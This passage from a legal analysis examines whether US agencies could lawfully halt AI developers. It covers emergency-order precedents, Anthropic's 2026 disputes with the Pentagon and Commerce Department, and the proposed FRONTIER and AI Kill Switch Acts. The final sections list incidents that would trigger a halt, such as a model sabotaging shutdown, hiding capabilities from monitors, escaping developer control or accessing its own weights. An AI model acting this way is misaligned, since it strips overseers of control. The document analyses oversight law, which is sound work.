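Even if Congress has waived public comment, a court may doubt that Congress meant to authorize such a broad order. In the mask case, the Tampa judge had to interpret a 1944 public health law that lets CDC take measures such as inspection, fumigation and "sanitation". She decided that sanitation meant cleaning something, not keeping it clean, and wrote that a mask "cleans nothing".

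The Supreme Court had already read the same law narrowly in 2021, when it held that the CDC probably could not use it to stop landlords from evicting tenants across the country. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly if it wants to give an agency powers of vast economic and political significance.

In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Court applied similar reasoning to an emergency power over workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had required employers with at least 100 workers, which together employed about 84 million people, to ensure that each worker was vaccinated or tested weekly. Congress had let OSHA issue emergency standards without public comment since 1970, so the objection that defeated the airport rule did not apply. The Court still blocked the standard, because it thought Congress had given OSHA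 power over dangers at work, not over a disease that people could catch almost anywhere.

The Court said OSHA could have regulated workplaces where the virus posed a special danger, such as laboratories that studied it or particularly crowded sites. But OSHA had chosen which employers to cover mainly by their number of employees, which had little to do with how dangerous each workplace was. The Court didn't object to the order just because it covered many companies.

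In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the President could not impose tariffs under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The case concerned what the President could do during an emergency, so it does not undermine the Seventh Circuit's conclusion that an emergency can last for years.

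Courts also defer less to agencies than they did when Corbett lost. The D.C. Circuit relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. TSA would probably still win the mask case because its emergency powers are broad. The dissenting judge agreed that TSA could require masks and dissented only because she thought Corbett had no right to sue. But an agency that stretches the meaning of a vaguer statute can no longer count on *Chevron*.

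FRA's industry-wide orders are fairly safe from this objection. Congress gave FRA its emergency power specifically for railroads, and FRA has used it for matters such as train parking and speed. A court would probably scrutinize an order to stop every train in the country more closely. An AI halt would be most at risk if the government relied on a general emergency law passed before anyone trained large AI models. A new statute that expressly let officials suspend AI training would remove most of the doubt.

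### Can one lawsuit free the whole industry?

If one company defeats an industry-wide order in court, its competitors may no longer have to follow it either. Under the APA, a court can "set aside" an unlawful agency action. Courts have usually understood this to mean vacatur, which cancels the action for everyone. In the airport case, the D.C. Circuit called vacatur "the ordinary remedy" for a rule that should have gone through public comment.

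In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited a related remedy, the universal injunction, which forbids the government to enforce a policy against anyone, including people who have not sued. The Court held that federal judges probably have no power to issue one. They can give complete relief to the people who sued, but generally not to everyone else. The Court expressly left open whether the APA lets courts vacate an agency action for everyone.

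After *CASA*, appeals courts continued to grant relief to whole industries. One vacated the airport rule less than two months later. In the truck case that November, brought by individual drivers, unions and a county, FMCSA asked for a narrower suspension, but the D.C. Circuit suspended the rule "in whole", relying on a separate statute about its review of certain agency actions. The next day, an FMCSA official told the states in *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Driver’s Licenses (CDLs)* (Thomas, 2025) that they could again issue the licenses under the old rules.

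This puts the government at a disadvantage when companies sue in several courts, because a single loss may be enough to end the order. In 2022 one court upheld CDC's mask order, another vacated it, and the government stopped enforcing it. TSA also dropped its mask directives, even though the D.C. Circuit had upheld them four months earlier.

The same thing could happen with an industry-wide pipeline order, because Congress sent those challenges to the district courts. Suppose a judge rules for one of the forty companies in the earlier example. Under *CASA*, an injunction should protect only that company. If the judge vacates the order instead, the other thirty-nine could raise their pressure again without having gone to court. If the Supreme Court later rejects vacatur that applies to companies that did not sue, each company would have to bring its own case, and those that could not afford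 a lawsuit would remain bound by the order.

A court can also find an order unlawful but leave it in force for a time. In the airport case, the D.C. Circuit was worried about the security risk if the checks stopped, so it delayed putting its ruling into effect until TSA had made a proper rule or decided that none was needed. In the meantime, airports still had to screen their workers, and TSA had to report its progress every 60 days.

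The truck case ended differently partly because FMCSA had not shown that its rule made anyone safer. An agency that documents the danger well is therefore more likely to prove good cause and, if it loses, more likely to persuade the court to keep the protection in place while the agency corrects its mistake.

### Which broad commands survived?

Congress's permission to skip public comment helped in these cases, but it was neither always necessary nor always enough:

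| Command | Had Congress waived public comment? | Who had to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad cybersecurity, TSA | Yes | Higher-risk railroads and those the military needs | Upheld |
| Masks, TSA | Not at issue | Transport operators and travelers | Upheld |
| Vaccination in health care, 2021 | No; the Court accepted good cause | Facilities that receive Medicare or Medicaid money | Allowed to take effect |
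| Vaccination or testing, OSHA | Yes | Employers with at least 100 workers | Blocked |
| Airport worker checks, TSA | No | The largest airports | Vacated, but left in force for a time |
| Masks, CDC | No | Transport operators and travelers | Vacated; appeals court later canceled the ruling |
| Truck licenses, FMCSA | No | States that issue licenses | Suspended |

The three commands that survived all concerned matters Congress had clearly assigned to the agency. The railroad and health care commands also covered groups with an obvious connection to the danger. OSHA lost, even though Congress had waived public comment, because the Court thought its standard went beyond occupational hazards. FMCSA was regulating a matter clearly within its field, but it lost because it had too little evidence and had not consulted the states.

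Seven cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and several involved a pandemic or national security. But the railroad directives are the best model for a broad order that has to last. Congress had expressly waived public comment, TSA kept its evidence up to date, officials outside the agency reviewed its decisions, and a permanent rule was on the way. TSA had also left out lower-risk railroads, although an agency that covers too few companies may be accused of singling them out unfairly.

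## Can a company object that it alone was ordered to stop?

A company can object, but it will rarely win just because its competitors are doing the same thing. Courts leave agencies wide freedom to choose whom to act against first. A company has a better case if the agency had time to hear its side and didn't, or if officials were punishing it for criticizing them. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, made both arguments against the Department of Defense. It won in one federal court and lost in another.

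### Ordered to stop before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. A company that receives its own order can rely on *Londoner* to claim a hearing, because the agency has judged it on individual grounds. It is harder to say whether the hearing has to come before the order.

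Courts answer it with a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical condition. He had a chance to reply in writing, but could get a full hearing only after the payments stopped. The Supreme Court decided that this was enough. It weighed:

- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would help
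- the government's interest, including the cost and delay that those safeguards would cause.

Five years later the Court considered orders to stop work in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). Congress had told the Secretary of the Interior to halt surface coal mining at once if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Mining companies challenged the law, and the trial court thought that letting inspectors stop a mine for 30 days without notice or a hearing denied due process, according to ELR's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*.

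The Supreme Court disagreed. According to the summary of the opinion on Justia, the government may take significant property without a prior hearing when a situation calls for swift action. Congress had also reduced the risk of mistakes by describing the danger in fairly specific terms and by letting a mine operator ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court.

*Hodel* is the best precedent for an emergency order to one company. FRA and PHMSA have similar powers to act on a stated danger, with a review soon afterwards. But the mining companies had challenged the procedure as a whole, so the Court decided only that it could work fairly, while accepting that inspectors would sometimes be wrong. A company could still show that a particular order was a mistake or that there was no emergency.

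The balance can favor the company when the matter isn't urgent. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and the President ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it respond. In August 2026 the same court held the government to a similar requirement in the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had publicly labeled a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the Hesai ruling in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the point that a general appeal to national security doesn't prove urgency.

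If an AI model was breaking into other companies' computers, the government could therefore order its developer to stop and hear the company's objections the following week. But if officials had spent two months writing a risk assessment, they would struggle to explain why they couldn't have shown it to the developer first. The hearing could be as simple as the agency sending its evidence in the morning and reading the company's reply that evening.

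### Competitors who do the same thing

In the 1950s, the auto parts supplier Moog Industries asked an appeals court to put a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order on hold. The FTC, which enforces competition law, had found that Moog's pricing was illegal and ordered it to stop. Chen explains in *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* that Moog argued it would lose money if its competitors could still use the same pricing practices. Another company, Niehoff, had asked the FTC itself for a delay.

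In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the FTC was in the best position to judge whether competitors were doing the same thing, and left it to the agency to decide whether to pursue them together or one at a time. Under the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a company has to raise its objection with the agency before going to court, which Moog had not done. A court can then overturn the agency's choice only for "a patent abuse of discretion", meaning an obvious one.

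The Court went a little further in *FTC v. Universal-Rundle* (1967). The FTC had ordered Universal-Rundle, which made plumbing fixtures, to stop giving discounts to customers who bought by the truckload. The company produced evidence that larger competitors offered similar discounts, and an appeals court told the FTC to investigate the industry before enforcing the order. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the competitors' discounts were not necessarily illegal and that the company had offered little evidence of how badly the order would hurt it. But the Court added that the FTC does not have unlimited power to "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry".

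The Court did not explain what would count as arbitrary destruction. An AI halt could come closer to it than an order about discounts, because a halt might stop most of a developer's business. A developer would have a serious argument if it had been idle for months while competitors ran models with the same known fault, but probably not if it had been idle for two weeks.

*Moog* also doesn't justify skipping a hearing. The FTC had already held proceedings and found that these companies broke the law, while an emergency order comes before any such finding. The decision lets an agency choose its first target, but the agency still needs evidence against that target and a reason to skip the hearing.

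A company can also challenge the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an arbitrary decision. If an agency treats two similar companies differently, it should be able to explain why. FRA gave its reasons when it ordered only Metro-North to act after the 2013 crash, citing that railroad's record and the precautions other railroads had already taken. An agency that had the same evidence about two companies but ordered only one to stop would need a better explanation than a shortage of staff, since a second order would take little extra work.

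### A class of one

A company could try to bring the same complaint as a constitutional claim of unequal treatment. Most such claims involve groups defined by traits such as race or sex, but the Supreme Court has allowed people to sue as a "class of one".

In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), Grace Olech wanted to connect her home to the public water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of access across her land, although it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. She believed officials were angry about an earlier lawsuit she had won. The Court held that she had a valid claim if the village had intentionally treated her differently from similar owners with no rational basis. The difference was easy to see because the village had applied a clear standard to everyone else.

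The Court narrowed this kind of claim in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), when it held that public employees can't bring one against their employer. The Court reasoned that some government decisions depend on individual judgment, and that treating people differently is an accepted result. In its example, a driver stopped for speeding on a busy highway can't complain of unequal treatment just because the police officer didn't stop the many others who were speeding. The ruling itself covers only public employment, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to some other decisions, including those of prosecutors.

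An emergency order looks more like the speeding ticket than the water connection. Regulators have to judge how dangerous a particular company is, often with incomplete information, and no two companies are likely to be in exactly the same position. To succeed, a company that objected would have to find a competitor that was similar in every important respect, and then rule out any rational reason for treating the two differently.

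A claim under the Administrative Procedure Act is usually more promising than a class-of-one claim, because the agency has to defend the reasons it gave at the time. In a class-of-one case, a court can generally accept any rational reason, even one the government's lawyers thought of later.

### When Congress names the company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that declare a particular person guilty and punish them without a trial. The ban applies to legislatures. An FRA order to close Blackwell, however severe, is not a bill of attainder because FRA is an executive agency acting under a general law.

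The question does arise if Congress names a company in a statute, as it did with Kaspersky Lab, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products from their computers, over fears that the Russian government could exploit them. Congress then passed a law barring the whole federal government from using anything the company made.

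Kaspersky lost its challenge to the law in *Kaspersky Lab v. DHS* (2018). The law targeted one company, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether it was a punishment. The court asked whether the law resembled historical punishments such as banishment, whether it reasonably served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had meant to punish. It concluded that Congress was protecting government computers from a future threat. Kaspersky argued that Congress could have passed a general rule for all risky software, but the court did not require Congress to choose the fairest or narrowest option.

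The company's challenge to the department's directive also failed. The court held that Kaspersky had no standing to sue, because the statute would keep its products out of federal computers even if the directive were struck down.

Kaspersky lost only its federal customers, who accounted for well under 1% of its US sales, and a law that stopped all of a developer's work would impose a much heavier burden. But the same court rejected a bill of attainder claim by TikTok in 2024, even though Congress had named its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and threatened the app's entire US business. Under these decisions, a law halting one named AI developer would probably survive such a claim if Congress had a credible safety purpose. Congress could avoid the question by giving an agency a general power and letting the agency choose the company.

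### Retaliation: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing a company for what it says, even through a power the government could otherwise use. Anthropic made this argument in 2026 after the Department of Defense designated it a supply chain risk. The designation excluded Anthropic from military work but, unlike an AI halt, left it free to keep training its models and selling them to the public.

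The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. It refused in a public statement on February 26.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designations on March 3 under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts and filed both cases on March 9.

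In San Francisco, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its statements, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The Pentagon's own memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, but its conduct suggested otherwise:

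- Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a high-level security clearance.
- Three days before he announced the designation, Hegseth had also threatened to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude.
- On March 4, the day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

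Lin also found that the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic first. The four-page memo claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it has no access to a model once the military has deployed it. The company could have corrected the mistake if the Pentagon had shown it the memo, so a hearing would have had value under the *Mathews* test. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months also made it hard to argue that the danger was urgent.

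The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are difficult to inspect. Almost the only reason it had left for treating Anthropic differently was that it did not trust the company, and Lin traced that distrust mainly to Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the Pentagon had misread the statute and had not properly considered milder measures. Anthropic lost a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

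The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge to the other designation, was much more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

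The statute in the California case covers an "adversary" that may sabotage a system, while the one in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that Anthropic was manipulating Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

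The definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. The government could better defend the missing hearing under the second statute, which normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond but lets an agency postpone both for an urgent national security interest. Hegseth had declared such an interest. If a court readily accepts that kind of declaration, a company has little protection against a false emergency.

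Both rulings were still in force in November 2026. The California court had issued a permanent injunction, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own work under the other statute, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's arguments that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped notice Congress required.

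The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based his forecast on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

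A developer facing an AI halt could often make a similar claim, because the leading developers regularly comment on AI policy and most have criticized the government at some point. But criticism alone wouldn't defeat an order. Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit case that the government won, in which it had made hostile remarks about labor unions but had a legitimate security reason for its action. If inspectors had documented a dangerous model, the government could show that it would have ordered the halt regardless of what the developer had said.

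### Export controls on two models

The government came closer to an AI halt in June 2026, when it restricted two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026), the Commerce Department notified the company on June 12 that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would be subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of sensitive goods and technology. Anthropic would need a license to export them.

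*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the measure as a block on foreign access. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, perhaps because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The export order therefore worked, for a time, like an order to stop deployment, but it did not stop Anthropic from training models.

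The department cited national security. Chow reported that officials had apparently found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. But Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls to the company. By contrast, when FRA or PHMSA issues an emergency order, it must describe the danger and explain how the company can obtain relief.

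Anthropic got the restrictions lifted by negotiating. On June 26 the government let the company provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organizations, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on the release of future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out these terms in a letter seen by Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

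Anthropic does not appear to have challenged the controls in court. A challenge would have been difficult because Congress exempted these export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirements and judicial review provisions. The company could still have made constitutional claims, but there was little time. In the Pentagon dispute, it took Anthropic 17 days to win a preliminary injunction in California and more than six months to get a final ruling from the D.C. Circuit, so a government that lifts an order within three weeks may never have to defend it in court.

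The export controls also show why it can be hard to prove that the government singled out one company. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had no formal order to challenge, but it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. If Anthropic had complained of unequal treatment, the government could have answered that it was restraining a competitor too.

### Which objections could stop a halt?

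If only one developer were ordered to stop, its strongest case would be to prove retaliation or show that the government had time for a hearing. Neither argument depends on what its competitors were doing. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens both arguments, at least where the government is choosing its own military suppliers. In a safety halt, the government would instead be restricting what the company can do with its own models, and courts generally give the government less freedom in that role.

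The objection that competitors can carry on is mainly a complaint about competition. It becomes a strong legal argument only if the government has much the same evidence about another developer and can't explain why it didn't stop that developer too, or if a long halt threatens to destroy the company for no good reason. A class-of-one claim adds little to this argument, and the ban on bills of attainder matters only if Congress itself names the developer.

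Even a successful objection would not extend the order to competitors, because a court can release the company that sued but will not normally tell an agency to halt others. A developer that wants its competitors to stop too has to persuade the officials who decide the order's scope.

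## Whom could the government halt under the AI bills now before Congress?

Two House bills would let the government order an AI halt, but each order would cover only one developer. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Neither bill provides for an industry-wide order like the pipeline regulator's. The Secretary of Commerce could come close by sending separate orders to several developers on the same day, but such a halt would be hard to sustain beyond about six weeks.

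### What the Commerce Secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would first have to find that this activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

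- gives help that isn't publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary could act before any accident and without showing that the developer had broken a rule. The harm might not have to be close, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. PHMSA's test for pipelines is stricter because it depends on whether harm may occur before a formal proceeding could finish. A developer would argue that the word "imminent" must narrow the bill's definition, and a court might agree.

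Some arguments for an industry-wide halt fit the definition poorly. Even if competition is pushing every developer to cut corners on safety, for example, the Secretary would have to trace a possible disaster to one developer's work on a particular model.

The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary had published methods that bear on the finding, the department would also have to apply them to the developer's work and attach the results. But section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none would have fewer requirements to meet. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could act without that official's agreement.

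Some of the evidence would come from outside the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire licensed organizations to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. An organization that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The referral would concern one developer's model and would not by itself show that competitors' models had the same problem.

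### Who could receive an order, and who must obey it

A developer becomes eligible for an order when it trains or starts to train a model above the 10^26 threshold, but section 8 has no further effect until the Secretary issues an order identifying that developer and the "model or models".

The bill's emergency power, unlike its auditing duties, does not depend on revenue or spending, so the Secretary could halt a small laboratory that had trained one frontier model and earned nothing from it. Yet Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill focuses on only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

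A developer training its first frontier model might dispute an order issued early in the training run. The bill counts it as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training", but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The developer could argue that its model is not a frontier model until training passes that figure. Congress could remove the doubt by expanding the definition to include models that a developer plans to train above the threshold.

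An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It would also bind anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them in the activity it restricts. A cloud company that hosts the model for the developer would probably have to stop once it learned of the order.

Unless it provided otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act would also apply to models made by modifying the original model and to models later trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings. This would prevent a developer from making small changes to a halted model and releasing it under a new name.

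These provisions extend the order to more models, but not to everyone who uses them. Suppose Developer A has published its model's weights, and another company downloads and fine-tunes them. The order applies to the modified model, but the company isn't A's affiliate or partner. The Secretary might have to issue the company a separate order, and could do so only if it counted as a frontier developer. Someone who merely ran the downloaded model would be even harder to reach. The bill therefore has no close equivalent of grounding an aircraft type.

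The Secretary could choose restrictions short of a complete halt. An order could bar particular users or uses, or forbid the developer to use a model internally until it had installed specified safeguards. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could fix the problem, describe how. The Secretary could issue an order even if nobody yet knew of a fix.

### The first 45 days

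The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice beforehand and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary could skip these steps by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent for them, but would then have to promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem after serving the order.

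Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 1. The developer has until June 11 to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The provisional order lapses on July 16, after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. A developer that applied on June 2 could be free of the order by July 9 if the Secretary took no further step.

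At the hearing, the developer would receive all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, and it may be a lower standard than the preponderance of evidence PHMSA needs for an industry-wide order. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, whereas a pipeline company can have an administrative law judge hear its case.

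To continue the halt, the Secretary would have to issue a final order while the provisional order was still in force. The final order would need the full written finding, and the Secretary must either have decided the developer's application or have received none in time. If the Secretary had not decided the application by July 16, the halt would end, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. PHMSA can keep its emergency orders from lapsing in this way by finding in writing that the hazard still exists.

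A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding based on current facts for each renewal. FRA's order on hand-operated switches governed railroads for more than two years without FRA having to make new findings to keep it in force. The developer can apply for release at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

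The FRONTIER Act would bar courts from reviewing or suspending a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the provisional order lapsed, a court might never review it. Courts could still hear claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. That exception does not clearly cover a developer who accepts that section 8 is valid but claims that the Secretary used it to punish criticism. Anthropic needed 17 days to win a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon on such a claim. Under the bill, a developer might have to wait 45 days for a court to hear one, although a judge could read the exception more broadly.

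The developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Sending every case to one court would avoid the differing rulings that can result when companies challenge pipeline orders in different districts.

A developer that disobeyed an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The bill counts a developer as "very large" if, among other things, it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. That is about $9 million a day, so the fine could exceed what such a company spends on development each day. People who willfully broke an order, or caused someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

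### Could the Secretary halt everyone with parallel orders?

The bill does not limit how many developers the Secretary can order to stop on the same day. An order must identify "the frontier developer", which suggests one order for each company. Federal law normally treats a singular word as covering the plural, so the Secretary might try to list several developers in one order. That would save little work, because the risk has to come from each developer's activity with its own model.

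If a model at Developer A escaped its controls and officials learned that four competitors trained their models in nearly the same way, the Secretary could describe the shared method in all five orders and cite the incident at A as evidence in each. For the four competitors, the Secretary would also need some reason to think that their models would behave similarly and that the result could be a disaster. Test results or incident reports from those companies would help. A suspicion based only on how much compute they had used would be much weaker, since section 8 requires the order to describe the dangerous acts, practices or circumstances "with reasonable particularity".

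The Secretary could probably do this at the provisional stage, which requires only a preliminary determination and lets the department skip the technical assessment. A halt of all five developers for up to 45 days would also be largely protected from court challenges, even if the evidence against some of them was weak. The bill's emergency power is therefore broader in practice than its duty to identify each developer suggests.

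Keeping all five idle after that would be much harder. The Secretary would need to write five full findings and might have to decide five hearings within a few weeks. Each developer would see the evidence used against it and could point out differences between its model and A's. If the department missed a deadline or lost a hearing for one developer, that developer could resume work while the others stayed idle. The Secretary would have to repeat the findings every 90 days for each developer still idle.

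The developers could also argue that the five orders were one rule, the objection that defeated TSA in the airport case. The FRONTIER Act requires public comment on regulations made under it, and five nearly identical orders based on one general judgment might look like a regulation. The Secretary would have a better answer than TSA did, because Congress would have created the power for emergencies and each developer would have its own finding and hearing. That answer would be weaker if the department had copied the same finding into all five orders.

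Parallel orders would also leave gaps that an industry-wide order could close. An order to all developers above a threshold could cover a company unknown to the government, or a model that a known developer began training after the order was issued. Under section 8, the Secretary has to know about the developer and the model before issuing an order. The bill's public registry would help the department find developers, but only those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register.

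Section 8 doesn't tell the Secretary to weigh the effect on the economy or on people who depend on the model. PHMSA must consider effects of this kind, as appropriate, before it binds a group of pipeline operators. If the Secretary stopped all five developers, hospitals or banks that relied on their models might have no substitute.

### The clause that closes other routes

The FRONTIER Act would also stop the government from using other powers to get around these limits. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers actions that officials take "in substantial part" for this reason, so they could not get around it just by adding another reason. An action that violated the clause would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue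 immediately.

The clause would bar the President from ordering an industry-wide halt on this ground, however strong the evidence. The President could not use a general emergency law or export controls to stop every developer above 10^26 operations. Even without the clause, courts might doubt that older laws allow such a halt.

The government could still act for other reasons. The Commerce Department cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026. If officials had mainly worried that foreign companies might copy the models, the clause would not have applied. If they had feared that the models would soon contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack, they would have had to use section 8, with its finding, time limits and hearing. A court would have to determine which concern had driven the decision, and officials might not have explained their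 reasons.

Oddly, the clause would leave officials fewer legal routes for stopping a model that threatened thousands of people than for stopping one that threatened dozens. A model that might kill 40 people and cause little property damage would not present a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. Section 8 would therefore not authorize a halt, but the clause would not forbid one either, so officials could use any other law that applied.

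A later Congress could still order or authorize a wider halt. But the FRONTIER Act would bar courts from reading any other law as authorizing such an action unless that law "expressly refers" to section 8. A bill creating a new industry-wide power would need to include that reference or risk a lawsuit over whether the power was valid.

This could already be a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not mention section 8. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no authority to shut down a model over an imminent catastrophe. The department might answer that it was responding to an incident that had already happened, but that answer would be weaker if officials were mainly worried about what the model might do next.

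### Halts under the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and only to "the covered entity at issue". The Secretary could not use this power before such an incident, however dangerous a model appeared. The bill's sponsors and the press describe a broader power. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that the government considers too dangerous.

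The list of incidents is fairly long, though, and most of them need not hurt anyone:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.
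- It does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

The two bills would therefore stop different models. If a laboratory test showed that an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Secretary of Commerce might be able to act under the FRONTIER Act, but Homeland Security would have no incident to act on. If a released model hid a trivial action from its monitors, Homeland Security could order a response, but Commerce would have to link that behavior to a possible disaster before acting.

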